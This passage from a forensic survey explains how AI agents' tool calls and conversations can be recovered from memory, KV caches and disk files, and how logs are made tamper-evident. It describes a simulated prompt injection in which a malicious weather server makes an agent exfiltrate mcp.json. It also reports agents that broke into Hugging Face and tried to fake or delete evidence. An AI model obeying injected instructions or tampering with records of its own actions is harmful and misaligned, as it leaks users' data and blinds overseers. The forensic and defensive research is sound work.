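The encryption key stays in the chip, so not even the developer has it. In practice, access depends on who has permission to read memory from inside the virtual machine. 00SEVen accepts connections only from a client with a particular certificate, which the virtual machine's owner installs, for example on an encrypted disk. Schwarz and Rossow trust this owner. If the owner is the developer, the developer decides who can inspect the machine.

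| Arrangement | Who can make a readable copy | Could the copy be independent? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the server | The developer | Only if outsiders control the copying and the hardware is trustworthy |
| The developer rents an ordinary virtual machine | The developer and the cloud provider | Yes, if the provider makes it |
| The developer rents an encrypted virtual machine | The developer and anyone it authorizes | Not if the developer controls all access |
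| The developer rents an encrypted virtual machine with inspection access for an outsider | The developer and the outsider | Possibly, if the outsider makes it |

For the last arrangement, the outsider would need its own certificate in the inspection program before the AI agent started work. The outsider would have to check the program's code and the attestation report, and confirm that the report also covered the certificate. Otherwise the developer could replace the certificate without the outsider knowing. The outsider would also have to stay in contact with the machine to notice any restart and to copy memory before the evidence disappeared.

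Nobody appears to have tested such an arrangement for AI agents. It would provide evidence only about the inspected machine, and the developer could still run another copy of the agent on a machine the outsider didn't know about.

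## Recovering an agent's tool calls from memory

Even in an accurate, untampered memory dump, most of the billions of bytes have nothing to do with the agent. Satter and colleagues wrote a program, MCPRecon, that searches a dump for an agent's tool calls and reconstructs them without log files. Their work won the best student paper award at a digital forensics conference in July 2026, according to DFRWS's *Digital Forensics Conference USA 2026 Highlights* (2026).

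### Messages between agents and tools

MCPRecon relies on the shared message format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The agent program contains an MCP client, which sends requests to MCP servers. Each server is a program that answers requests and offers one or more tools, and it can run on the same computer as the agent.

The client and server can communicate in two ways. In stdio mode, the client starts the server on the same machine and they communicate through a pipe or similar channel. In HTTP mode, the server runs independently, often on another machine, and receives messages the way a website does.

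Either way, the messages follow a convention called JSON-RPC 2.0. They are written in JSON, a text format that puts names and values inside braces. A request contains a method, the name of the operation to run, and an identifier, usually a small number. The response has the same identifier and contains either a result or an error. One-way messages, called notifications, have no identifier because they get no response.

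The `tools/list` and `tools/call` methods are especially useful to an investigator. The client uses `tools/list` to ask which tools a server offers, and the response contains each tool's name, description and input schema, which lists the inputs the tool expects. The client uses `tools/call` to run a tool, and this request contains the tool's name and its arguments, the actual inputs.

Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) requires all these messages to use UTF-8, a standard text encoding, so an investigator can read them directly if they survive in memory. Satter and colleagues found most of them as plain text in the heap, where a program keeps data it creates while running.

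### How MCPRecon works

MCPRecon starts with a memory dump and works through six steps:

1. **Find candidate processes.** The investigator can give MCPRecon the process number of the agent program to narrow the search. MCPRecon also looks for related processes, such as tool servers that the agent program started.
2. **Extract their memory.** It copies the parts of each process's memory that are most likely to contain messages, including the heap.
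3. **Search for anchors.** An anchor is a fixed string that appears in the messages, such as `"jsonrpc"` or `tools/call`.
4. **Carve and validate.** Around each anchor, MCPRecon cuts out whatever looks like a complete JSON object. It keeps the object only if it is valid JSON, has the structure of a JSON-RPC message and has something to do with MCP.
5. **Pair requests with responses.** It groups the messages into sessions by process, position in memory and server address. Within each session, it matches each request to the response with the same identifier.
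6. **Put the calls in order.** It sorts them by identifier, from lowest to highest.

The first two steps depend on the kernel's process list and page tables, so the copying errors described earlier could make MCPRecon miss a process or attribute a call to the wrong one.

The published rule for the last part of step 4 seems too narrow. It keeps a message if it has an MCP method name or contains parts of a tool's schema, but an ordinary response to a tool call has neither. Satter and colleagues report recovering such responses, so the program must also accept other signs.

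### A weather call in raw memory

Suppose an agent on a laptop looked up the weather in Oslo on Monday 9 March 2026, using a tool called `get_forecast`. An investigator copies the laptop's memory, and MCPRecon finds the anchor `"jsonrpc"` in the memory of process 4127, the agent program. The bytes around it look like this, with the position on the left and the same bytes as text on the right:

```
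0x1a40  7b 22 6a 73 6f 6e 72 70 63 22 3a 22 32 2e 30 22  {"jsonrpc":"2.0"
0x1a50  2c 22 69 64 22 3a 34 2c 22 6d 65 74 68 6f 64 22  ,"id":4,"method"
0x1a60  3a 22 74 6f 6f 6c 73 2f 63 61 6c 6c 22 2c 22 70  :"tools/call","p
```

The object starts at the opening brace, one byte before the anchor. One way to find its end is to count braces, adding one for each opening brace and subtracting one for each closing brace. The object ends when the count returns to zero. This gives a complete request, followed in memory by a row of zero bytes:

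```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":4,"method":"tools/call","params":
{"name":"get_forecast","arguments":{"city":"Oslo","days":1}}}
```

The request passes all three tests, since it is valid JSON, has the fields of a JSON-RPC request and uses an MCP method. Elsewhere in the same process, MCPRecon finds a response that is also numbered 4:

```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":4,"result":{"content":[{"type":"text",
"text":"Tue 10 Mar: rain, 7 C"}],"isError":false}}
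```

It also finds the server's earlier list of tools, in which the schema for `get_forecast` requires a city as text and a number of days as an integer. The arguments in the request fit this schema, which makes it more likely that the request is genuine.

A third anchor leads to `{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":3,"method":"tools/ca`, followed by part of an image. Something has overwritten the rest of the message, so the fragment fails the first test and MCPRecon discards it. A person reading the dump could still infer that request 3 was probably a tool call, but not which tool the agent used.

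The reconstructed event is as follows:

| Detail | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Process 4127, the agent program | Location of the request in memory |
| Tool | `get_forecast` | Request |
| Arguments | Oslo, one day | Request |
| Reported outcome | Success, with rain and 7 °C | Response with the same identifier |
| Order | Probably after request 3 | Identifiers |
| Time | Unknown, but probably 9 March | The forecast is for the following day |

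The messages have no timestamps. The date in this example comes from the forecast, and many tools return nothing that would help date a call.

### What survived on the test machine

Satter and colleagues tested MCPRecon in six configurations, using two clients with three server setups each. The clients were Codex CLI, a command-line coding agent, and GitHub Copilot in the code editor VS Code. Each client connected to a weather server the team had written, once in stdio mode and once in HTTP mode, and to Context7, another developer's server that retrieves programming documentation.

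Each configuration received three prompts. The first asked which tools were available, and the other two required the agent to use a tool with different inputs, for example to get the current weather in Manchester and then a five-day forecast. Everything ran in an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. After the third prompt, the researchers took a snapshot of the machine's memory and compared what MCPRecon found with their own record of the session.

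When the configurations ran separately, MCPRecon recovered messages for all 18 prompts. This is encouraging, but the 18 results come from only six dumps. A method that fully succeeds with just 61% of dumps would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row:

*0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05*

The HTTP server also ran inside the virtual machine, so the dump covered both ends of every exchange. If the server had been remote, the dump would have contained only the client's copy.

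In a second test, the researchers ran both clients on the same machine, went through all the prompts and took a single snapshot at the end. This time MCPRecon recovered messages for 12 of the 18 prompts.

| Configuration | Listing the tools | First tool use | Second tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, weather (stdio) | Found | Found | Found |
| Codex, weather (HTTP) | Found | Missing | Found |
| Codex, Context7 (stdio) | Found | Missing | Found |
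| Copilot, weather (HTTP) | Missing | Found | Found |
| Copilot, weather (stdio) | Missing | Found | Missing |
| Copilot, Context7 (stdio) | Missing | Found | Found |

MCPRecon found three of the six tool lists, four of the six first uses and five of the six second uses. This pattern would make sense if older messages are more likely to disappear, but the client seems to matter too, since all the Codex tool lists survived and none of the Copilot ones did. A single dump is not enough to separate these explanations.

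Satter and colleagues think that the clients overwrote some messages as they kept allocating memory, and that running the clients together made this worse. Garbage collection, which many programming languages use to automatically free memory a program no longer needs, may also contribute to the loss. *Assessing the Forensic Viability of Android Memory Analysis Across Production Builds* (2026) cites earlier research on phones in which the timing of garbage collection significantly affected how much data investigators could recover.

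The snapshots were taken soon after short series of prompts, so the tests do not show how long a tool call remains readable. On a server where agents work all day, most of the calls from a morning incident might be unreadable by the afternoon.

### What a missing call means

Satter and colleagues warn that if MCPRecon finds no trace of a call, this is not evidence that the call never happened. How close that is to the truth depends on how often calls survive. In the combined test, MCPRecon found 9 of the 12 tool uses, or 75%. If that rate applied to a real case, an investigator who thought there was a 50% chance that the agent had made a certain call should lower this to 20% after finding no trace of it:

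*0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.20*

If only 5% of calls survived until the dump, not finding a call would lower the probability that the agent made it from 50% to about 49%. Investigators rarely know the survival rate for the machine they are examining, so they should give little weight to a missing call.

MCPRecon could also report a call that never took place. The researchers measured whether it found the expected messages, whether it could pair them, whether they were valid and which kinds it recovered, but none of these measures is a false positive rate.

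False positives could easily arise on a developer's computer. For example, the Model Context Protocol documentation page *Streamable HTTP* (2026) contains a complete `tools/call` request for the weather in Seattle. If a developer pasted it into a file in VS Code, the editor's memory would contain a valid request that no agent had sent. Satter and colleagues advise against relying on an isolated request and recommend checking that it agrees with a response and with the tool's schema. These checks would help in the Seattle example, but not if the file also contained a matching response.

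No direct follow-up to MCPRecon seems to have appeared yet. The related study *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) captured memory during chats with language models running on the user's own computer. In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed an order of volatility for AI systems in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. They rank the agent program's memory as more volatile than its logs and consider it recoverable in principle, but say that software for interpreting AI programs' data in a memory dump is still lacking. MCPRecon partly fills this gap, but only for messages in one format.

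### A simulated data theft

Satter and colleagues also tested MCPRecon on an attack. They changed their weather server so that it answered the first three requests normally and added hidden instructions to its fourth answer. The instructions told the agent to find a file called `mcp.json` in the user's workspace and send its contents back to the server, disguised as an input to another weather request.

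In tests of four language models in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the attack worked consistently with Composer 1 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT 5.2 Low and Sonnet 4.5 identified the instructions as an attack and refused to follow them, but did not directly warn the user. When the attack succeeded, users who didn't expand hidden text saw only a second weather request that looked like a retry and a note that the agent had read a file.

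MCPRecon found the request that carried the stolen data, which was in the argument meant for a country's name. The request also contained the weather tool's name, though the paper is inconsistent about which of the server's tools this was. MCPRecon did not find the server's response with the hidden instructions. The researchers then searched the dump by hand and found no copy, probably because other data had overwritten it.

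An investigator with only this dump would know that the agent had sent private data to a weather server, but not that hidden instructions from the server had caused this. The investigator might conclude that the agent had acted on its own and blame its developer for something the server's operator did. The model had processed the hidden instructions, so evidence of them might survive on the machine that ran it.

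MCPRecon might also miss the agent reading the file. Agents often have built-in tools that don't use MCP, and Cursor's agent presumably used one of these, since the MCP server was for weather.

### The trouble with identifiers

MCPRecon uses identifiers to pair messages and to put calls in order, but the protocol was not designed for either purpose in an investigation. JSON-RPC does not require identifiers to increase. Many programs number their requests 1, 2, 3 and so on, but a program could use random numbers instead, which would not show the order of the calls. Each client also numbers its own requests, so identifiers cannot show whether Codex's request 4 came before Copilot's request 5.

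Pairing requests with responses has also become less certain. Model Context Protocol (2024) did not allow a client to use the same identifier twice in one session. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), which describes the July 2026 version, forbids reusing an identifier only while the earlier request is still waiting for a response. A client may therefore use identifier 4 for a weather request and, once it has the response, use 4 again to delete a file. If the dump contains both requests but only one response, MCPRecon could pair the response with the wrong request.

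The new version also removed sessions and the opening exchange of messages that started them, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Satter and colleagues had used one of those messages to identify the start of a session. MCPRecon's basic approach should still work because the anchors `"jsonrpc"` and `tools/call` are still in use, but the researchers tested it with servers that followed the rules of early 2025.

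Counting calls can also be misleading, because two almost identical requests in memory may represent one action or two. If the connection breaks before an HTTP response is complete, the client has to send the request again with a new identifier. It also repeats a request when the server needs more information from the user.

Some of the changes could help investigators. Clients should now include their name and version in every request, although nobody verifies them. A request can also carry a trace identifier, which companies use to follow one operation through several systems. If the web service that received the request stored the same identifier, an investigator could match the request in memory to a record that the operator does not control.

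### From a request to an action

A request in memory does not prove that the agent did anything. The client assembles a request before sending it, so a request without a response may never have left the machine. A matching response is better evidence that the server received the request, but it contains only what the server reported, which may be false, as in the earlier spreadsheet example.

The evidence needed beyond a recovered request depends on the type of harm. In the simulated theft, the request itself contained the stolen data, so the harm was done as soon as the server received it. If a request instead tells a tool to delete a customer's account, the investigator also needs to check whether the account is gone. Payments and emails need a similar check, and a bank or mail provider may have a record of them.

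The agents themselves may also try to create false records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reports that investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts, with limited success in faking tool calls. The paper concludes that evidence of agents' actions should not depend entirely on records the agents can influence.

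An agent might be able to influence MCPRecon's results without special privileges. It could write a false request and a matching response to a file, then open the file in the editor, as in the Seattle example. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would work.

### Which tamperers the study covers

As noted earlier, the results exclude cases where the kernel or the copying process is compromised, because memory then "cannot be trusted". This exclusion determines which of the three possible tamperers the results apply to.

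The results are most useful against an agent with ordinary user rights. If the agent deletes its transcript, its tool calls may still be in memory. The agent might be able to close the agent program or keep the computer busy until other data overwrites the calls, but it would have to do this before anyone copied the memory.

The study only partly covers an intruder with administrator rights. It includes malicious software that changes settings and deletes files, but not an intruder who installs a kernel rootkit. An investigator may not be able to tell which of the two happened.

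The exclusion leaves out dishonest operators. Satter and colleagues were effectively the operators in their experiments, since they owned the virtual machine, made the snapshots and kept an honest record of what the agents had done. Their results therefore show what MCPRecon can recover when the operator cooperates.

Research on databases has the same limitation. Wagner, Nissan and Rasin considered a privileged attacker who temporarily switches off a database's audit log. They showed that different kinds of query leave recognizable patterns in the database program's memory, and that investigators can compare these patterns with the log. But the comparison requires a "trusted memory snapshot", which an operator under investigation cannot supply.

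MCP messages may also be easier to forge than the evidence in the experiments with students. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues suggested that forgeries often fail because changing metadata creates new inconsistencies, and MCP messages have very little. They have no timestamp, and the protocol does not require a signature. An operator could change "Oslo" to "Rome" in the example by replacing four bytes, and the request would still match its response and the tool's schema. The operator would also need to change "Oslo" in the conversation and in any other copies of the request.

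Satter and colleagues have published MCPRecon's source code, so other researchers can check their work. An operator can also run MCPRecon on an altered dump and correct any visible mistakes before handing the dump over.

A staged run would not require these corrections, since MCPRecon would recover genuine requests and responses with matching identifiers. If the operator staged the weather call on Thursday, the investigator might notice that the response contained Friday's forecast instead of Tuesday's. But an operator who also ran the weather server could make it return Tuesday's forecast again.

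## Recovering conversations from a model's working state

In the simulated data theft, the hidden instructions had disappeared from the agent program's memory but might have survived in the memory of the computer that ran the model. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes ORISA, a tool that searches this kind of memory to recover deleted conversations from phone apps that run a language model on the phone itself. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its May 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Oygenblik also calls the tool RELIC in the March 2026 announcement, *ORISA Accepted to IEEE SP 2026*.

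### Tokens and the KV cache

Before a language model can process text, a tokenizer divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in the model's fixed vocabulary, so "Delete the account" might become the list 6571, 279, 2759. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the list and repeats. The list contains both the text the model received and the text it wrote, and anyone with the same tokenizer can turn it back into words.

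The model predicts each token from all the earlier ones. Each of its layers calculates two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Roughly, the keys determine which earlier tokens are relevant, and the values carry the information the layer takes from them. Neither changes as the conversation continues, so the software stores them in the KV cache to avoid calculating them again.

Each entry in the cache is a set of numbers corresponding to one token. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports that someone who has the cache and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can reconstruct the prompt. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the cache of a single layer is enough. Scrambling the cache may not prevent recovery. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) reports recovering every token of 3,000 prompts from caches scrambled by a protection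 scheme, although that figure does not measure whether the tokens were in the right order.

A model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows this window, the app drops the oldest part from it, but the tokens and cache entries for that part can stay in memory until something overwrites them.

### How ORISA works

Xu and colleagues got the idea from Iris, an Android chat app that stored no conversations on disk. Its cache grew from 7.71 MB to 19.48 MB over several turns of one conversation. When they deleted the conversation, the app discarded the cache's address but left the cached numbers in place.

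ORISA starts with a copy of the app's memory and files, and works through five steps:

1. **Identify the model file.** A phone may contain several models, and the cache makes sense only with the right one. ORISA finds a description of the model in memory, including its number of layers, and looks for the file that matches it.
2. **Recover the token list.** If the app still has the list's address, ORISA follows it. Otherwise it searches memory for blocks of numbers that all fall within the model's vocabulary and have valid positions in a conversation. The tokenizer in the model file then turns the numbers into text.
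3. **Recover the cache.** ORISA calculates how much space the cache needs, searches for a block that is large enough and checks each entry's position against the token list. It continues past the active context for as long as the entries match.
4. **Extend the cache.** It copies the entries into a cache with a larger context window and resets the counters, so that the software treats the dropped text as current.
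5. **Load everything into a new session.** On another computer, the same model receives the recovered tokens and cache, along with the state of the random number generator that helps choose each token. The investigator can then continue the conversation.

### What survived on the phone

The researchers tested ORISA on a Google Pixel 6 with ten popular Android apps. In each app, they ran three model architectures (Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) with context windows of 256 and 512 tokens, for a total of 60 configurations. They fed each session invented project notes, with details such as a PIN and a contact's name, until the conversation reached at least 1,024 tokens. They then deleted the conversation in the app and copied the app's memory.

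ORISA recovered all the tokens and cache data within the active context in all 60 configurations. Outside that context, it recovered an average of 38.0% of the tokens and 32.6% of the cache data, according to the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives 32.6% for tokens and 38.6% for the cache. Those figures seem to be mixed up, since 38.6% is the cache average for just one app, PocketPal.

Some individual results are also hard to reconcile with the published procedure, which accepts only cache entries that match a recovered token. In one Iris session, ORISA recovered 138 dropped tokens but enough cache data for about 174, so the figures for dropped text are less certain than those for the active context.

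All ten apps run their models with llama.cpp, so they are not ten independent tests. Xu and colleagues also adapted ORISA to one app that uses mllm instead, and recovered 493 tokens from a conversation with a 256-token window. The app was still running every time they copied its memory, and the conversations were far shorter than many agents' sessions.

The token list can contain text that the user never sees. In one app, ORISA recovered the standing instructions that the app placed before the conversation. For an agent such as OpenClaw, which does not permanently store the full text it sends to the model, a token list on the machine running the model could supply the missing text.

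### Answers from the revived session

Recovered tokens record text the model processed or wrote during the original session. When an investigator questions the revived session, the model's answers are new text, written after the seizure. Xu and colleagues say investigators can treat these answers as "credible evidence" because they match what the original session would have said.

They tested this with 30 sessions, each containing 20 invented notes. They asked the original and revived sessions the same 15 questions, ten about notes they had supplied and five about notes they had not. The instructions told the model to reply "Not in prior messages" if it had not received the information. The original and revived sessions gave identical totals:

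| Questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 about notes in the conversation | 291 recalled the note | 9 missed it or got it wrong |
| 150 about notes never supplied | 124 said it was not there | 26 invented an answer |

One model, asked for a client's passphrase that it had never received, answered "DEBUG-ON-2025".

The matching totals are good evidence that ORISA restored the sessions accurately. They do not make the answers true, since both versions invented information for 17% of the questions about missing notes. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a conversation contained a passphrase, and the revived session supplies one. The answer multiplies the odds by about 5.6:

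*(291/300) ÷ (26/150) = 0.970 ÷ 0.173 ≈ 5.6*

The probability that the conversation contained a passphrase rises to about 85%. If it was only 10% beforehand, it rises to about 38%.

This test used a context window large enough for the whole conversation, so it did not cover sessions that ORISA had extended with dropped text. In a separate test of extended sessions, the researchers supplied 94 notes on average, and the models correctly listed 46, about half. An average of 27 notes were still in the original context, so the paper describes the result as 169.6% of the original session's knowledge. That test did not count notes the models invented.

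A revived session can omit something that was in the original conversation, so an omission is not good evidence that the conversation never included it. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, loaded a saved conversation containing a secret into another user's session 200 times. The saved state was present every time, but the models repeated the secret in only 126 trials. Two models each repeated it in all 50 of their trials, while another did so once in 50.

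The model's answers should rarely add facts to the record. ORISA checks the cache against the token list, so anything the model could accurately report should already be in the tokens, which the investigator can read directly. If only the cache survives, converting its entries back into tokens would be more reliable than questioning the model.

Xu and colleagues also suggest asking the model about a suspect's intentions, but its only information about these comes from the conversation. In their ethics section, they warn that an investigator's questions can influence the answers and that investigators could read too much into those answers. They recommend monitoring this influence and note that investigators can always return to the recovered state and start again.

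A revived session may be more useful for experiments. In the simulated theft, an investigator who had recovered the full text could run the model many times with and without the hidden instructions and compare how often it tried to send the file. This would help establish whether the instructions caused the theft, but proving that the agent sent the file would still require a record.

### How long a cache lasts in a data centre

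Many agents use models that run in data centres, on graphics processors (GPUs) with their own memory. The size of the cache depends on the model's shape. Consider a model with 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) that are 128 numbers wide. If each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, the cache for one token takes up:

*2 (key and value) × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB*

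The model's working state for a 100,000-token conversation would need about 13.1 GB. The conversation's token list would need 400 KB, at 4 bytes per token, so the list is much easier to keep.

*When Shuffling Fails* used an NVIDIA A100 GPU, which has 80 GB of memory. If the model's weights take up 16 GB, the other 64 GB can hold the cache for about 488,000 tokens, enough for four conversations of 100,000 tokens each. A server processing 5,000 new tokens per second across all its users would fill that space in about 98 seconds and then have to reuse it. The phone apps had only one user and spare room in the cache, which helps explain why some of the dropped text survived.

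Keeping a cache for longer also saves operators a lot of repeated computation, because an agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) notes that llama.cpp's server keeps caches between requests and reuses the part that matches the beginning of the new request. *Shadow in the Cache* reports that some services move caches from GPU memory to other memory or to permanent storage. An investigator might find those copies much later, but an operator can delete or replace copies on its own storage as easily as a log file.

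### Text left in the server's main memory

The conversation also passes through the server's main memory as ordinary text. Ibrahim and colleagues sent requests from 12 users, one after another, to a model server running on a local computer. They then found 110 copies of text from 11 of the 12 users in its memory. A single request left 13 or 14 copies, because the software copies the text as it reads and reformats it, and does not erase the old copies. Text also remained in main memory when part of the model ran on a GPU.

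After the server program stopped, the researchers found no text in the areas of memory they examined. But LM Studio, a program for running models locally, wrote prompts to a log file by default, and the prompts were still there days later.

Ibrahim and colleagues then modified the server to erase the KV cache and some of the text after use. The number of copies fell to 78, but text from 11 of the 12 users remained. Erasing the cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6%. An operator could therefore erase caches routinely for legitimate privacy reasons with little effect on speed, so an empty cache would not be evidence of concealment.

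The user's computer may also have a copy of the conversation, even if the model runs elsewhere. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports that traces of conversations remained in main memory after the app was deleted, as long as the computer had not restarted.

### Copying GPU memory

A dump of main memory does not include the GPU's own memory, so investigators have to copy that separately. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered 30 models from dumps of both memories, and every restored model was as accurate as the original. Most were image classifiers, and the researchers were looking for weights, not conversations.

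The researchers found that GPU memory contained long rows of numbers with nothing to mark where one set ended and the next began. The addresses and dimensions needed to interpret them were in main memory. An investigator looking for a KV cache on a GPU would probably also need dumps of both GPU and main memory.

The researchers copied the GPU's memory just after main memory, so the two dumps came from slightly different times. On a busy model server, this could cause the same kind of error as inconsistent page tables. Main memory might list a block of the cache as part of one user's conversation after the GPU had reused it for somebody else's. The researchers used NVIDIA's debugging software, which runs on the machine under investigation, so an operator could interfere with it.

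No published study seems to have recovered an agent's conversation from the memory of a data-centre GPU. Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024), in *A step in a new direction*, examined NVIDIA's open-source driver code to develop forensic tools for GPU memory, partly because malicious software can hide there. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, recovered the code and weights of 21 models, including Llama 3, but copied only main memory and assumed that nobody had tampered with the dump. Scanlon (2026), in *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, calls for more research into the traces that local models leave and into how providers disclose their records.

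Other researchers have found conversations in GPU memory while looking for security flaws. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that one program could read another program's model responses from a small working area in some GPUs made by Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses* reports that this would not have worked on most data-centre machines, because NVIDIA's chips already cleared that area.

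### Forging a model's working state

Xu and colleagues assume that the suspect is an "average, normal user" who deletes a conversation in the app and leaves the app running. They exclude more capable suspects, who might rewrite the app or encrypt its memory. App developers could also block this kind of recovery by running the model in protected memory, as Wang, Shi and colleagues propose for phones in *TZ-LLM*.

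An operator can easily fake this kind of evidence by giving the model an invented conversation, because the model will then calculate a cache that matches the tokens. This takes less work than staging a full run, since it needs no tool calls or requests to outside services. ORISA loads its recovered state with a function built into llama.cpp, and an operator could use the same function to load a false state.

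Investigators could check for careless forgeries by recomputing the cache from the recovered tokens and comparing it with the recovered cache. A large difference would suggest that someone had changed the tokens or the cache but not both. They could also calculate how likely the model was to write each of its supposed replies, since a reply written by a person may contain words that the model would rarely choose. However, an operator could pass both checks by changing only the user's instructions and letting the model write a new reply. Nobody appears to have tested these checks on forged conversations.

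If an outside provider runs the model, the model's token list or cache could be an independent source. The cache might last only minutes, though, so the provider would have to copy it almost immediately. A written record would be easier to preserve, and Xu and colleagues note that cloud providers routinely log requests and responses and can disclose them to law enforcement.

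## Agent files, tamper-evident logs and records held by others

A KV cache on a busy server may last only minutes, but an agent's files can stay on disk for months. The files are easy to rewrite, but cryptography can make changes detectable, and other parties may have their own records of the same events. A log backed by cryptography or outside records is a much stronger alternative to memory evidence than a plain text file is.

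### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert compared disk copies to find out which files the OpenClaw assistant changes. They first read its source code to learn where it might store data, then installed it in a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They copied the disk after each step, such as setting up OpenClaw or giving it an instruction, and used a program to list every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed since the previous copy. They then filtered out the operating system's background activity and examined the remaining changes.

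The session transcript was the richest source. It gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it in the result. For commands, it can include the running time and exit code. It may also contain the model's reasoning, although providers of some leading models return only a summary. With some models, OpenClaw doesn't show the user the reasoning or tool details, so an investigator can't assume the user saw everything in the transcript.

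When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript and adds "deleted" and the time to the file's name. It also keeps backups of old settings, which show roughly what the agent had permission to do at a given time. But it may remove an entry from its list of helper agents as soon as the helper finishes or, by default, an hour after creating the entry.

Gruber and Hilgert sort all these traces into five groups:

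| Group | What an investigator can learn | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model arrived at an action | Reasoning text, changes of model |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was set up to do | Settings, persona files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information the agent had gathered | Notes, a searchable database |
| Communication | Who exchanged messages with the agent | Telegram and WhatsApp messages, attachments |
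| Actions and effects | What the agent did | Tool calls, history of scheduled tasks |

They checked the groups against published lists of traces from two other AI systems, and everything fitted. They did not examine those systems themselves.

In the study, the same instruction also sometimes left different traces. When a user asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. Gruber and Hilgert say this happens because the model's output is partly random, the notes it receives change over time, and outside services return different results. The locations and formats of the files stayed the same.

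A missing scheduled task is therefore weak evidence that somebody deleted one. Investigators also can't test a transcript by repeating the instruction and expecting identical files, because the agent's actions vary between runs. An operator who wants to stage a harmless run can repeat the instruction until the agent behaves well, and every attempt produces genuine files.

The study covered one version of a program that changes quickly, on one operating system, and left out memory and network traffic.

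### Files from local model apps

Apps that run language models on the user's own computer also leave files behind. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), in *LangurTrace*, examined six such apps on Windows 11 by downloading models, chatting and uploading files, then deleting half of these items through the apps' own menus. The table shows how many deleted items the researchers' software recovered from the disk. A dash means they gave no figure.

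| App | Model downloads | Chats | Uploaded files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| Chatbox | – | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| LM Studio | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Msty | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Jan | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 | – |
| GPT4All | 0 of 5 | 0 of 50 | – |

Recovery depended mostly on whether the app kept a second copy. Jan writes a detailed log that includes conversation text, and Chatbox makes periodic backups. A user who knows about the second copy can delete it too. The zero recovery results may understate what can be recovered, because Jeong and colleagues did not try general methods of recovering deleted files.

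*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* reports a test with ten prompts in each of three programs. After a normal shutdown, LM Studio's files contained every prompt and answer. Ollama's history file contained every prompt typed at its command line but none of the answers. In llama.cpp's interactive mode, no prompts reached the disk, so memory might be the only place to find them.

Ollama's history omits requests from other programs, including agents. LM Studio keeps a separate history of such requests. The user can redirect or discard Ollama's server log.

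The next table shows who can edit these files without exploiting a flaw. An operator who owns the machine can edit all of them.

| File | Who else can edit it |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's transcripts, settings, notes and task history | The agent, its user and any administrator |
| OpenClaw's runtime log | The same people and programs, until OpenClaw deletes it |
| Chats and logs of local model apps in the user's folders | The user, programs the user runs and any administrator |
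| Model files of an Ollama service on Linux | The service's own account and any administrator |
| A copy of a log on a separate server | That server's administrators |

### A hash chain with four entries

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* recommends that the makers of these apps link log entries with hashes. In a hash chain, each entry's digest depends on the entry and the previous digest.

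Suppose an agent makes four payments and logs each amount. A real log would use a hash function such as SHA-256, but this example uses a simpler one that adds the payment to the previous digest, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 37 × (0 + 40) = 1,480 | 480 |
| 2 | €900 | 37 × (480 + 900) = 51,060 | 060 |
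| 3 | €25 | 37 × (60 + 25) = 3,145 | 145 |
| 4 | €60 | 37 × (145 + 60) = 7,585 | 585 |

Somebody then changes the second payment to €90. The calculation for entry 2 now gives 21,090, so its digest should be 090, but the log still has 060. If the forger corrects that digest, entry 3 no longer fits:

*37 × (90 + 25) = 4,255, which gives 255 instead of 145*

The forger has to recalculate every later digest, and the chain then ends in 655 instead of 585. (With the toy function, the forger could avoid this by choosing €1,900, which gives the same digest as €900. SHA-256 prevents this in practice.)

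A computer can recalculate a real chain very quickly, and the result is consistent. Only someone who already has the original final digest, 585, can tell that the log has changed. Removing the last entry is even easier because the first three entries still form a valid chain.

### Forward security

A secret key can prevent an intruder from recalculating the chain. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a method for a machine that might be broken into and that only occasionally contacts a trusted machine elsewhere. The two machines share a secret starting key, *A₀*. For each new entry, the logging machine does the following:

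1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key, *Aⱼ*, to compute an authentication code for the new end of the chain.
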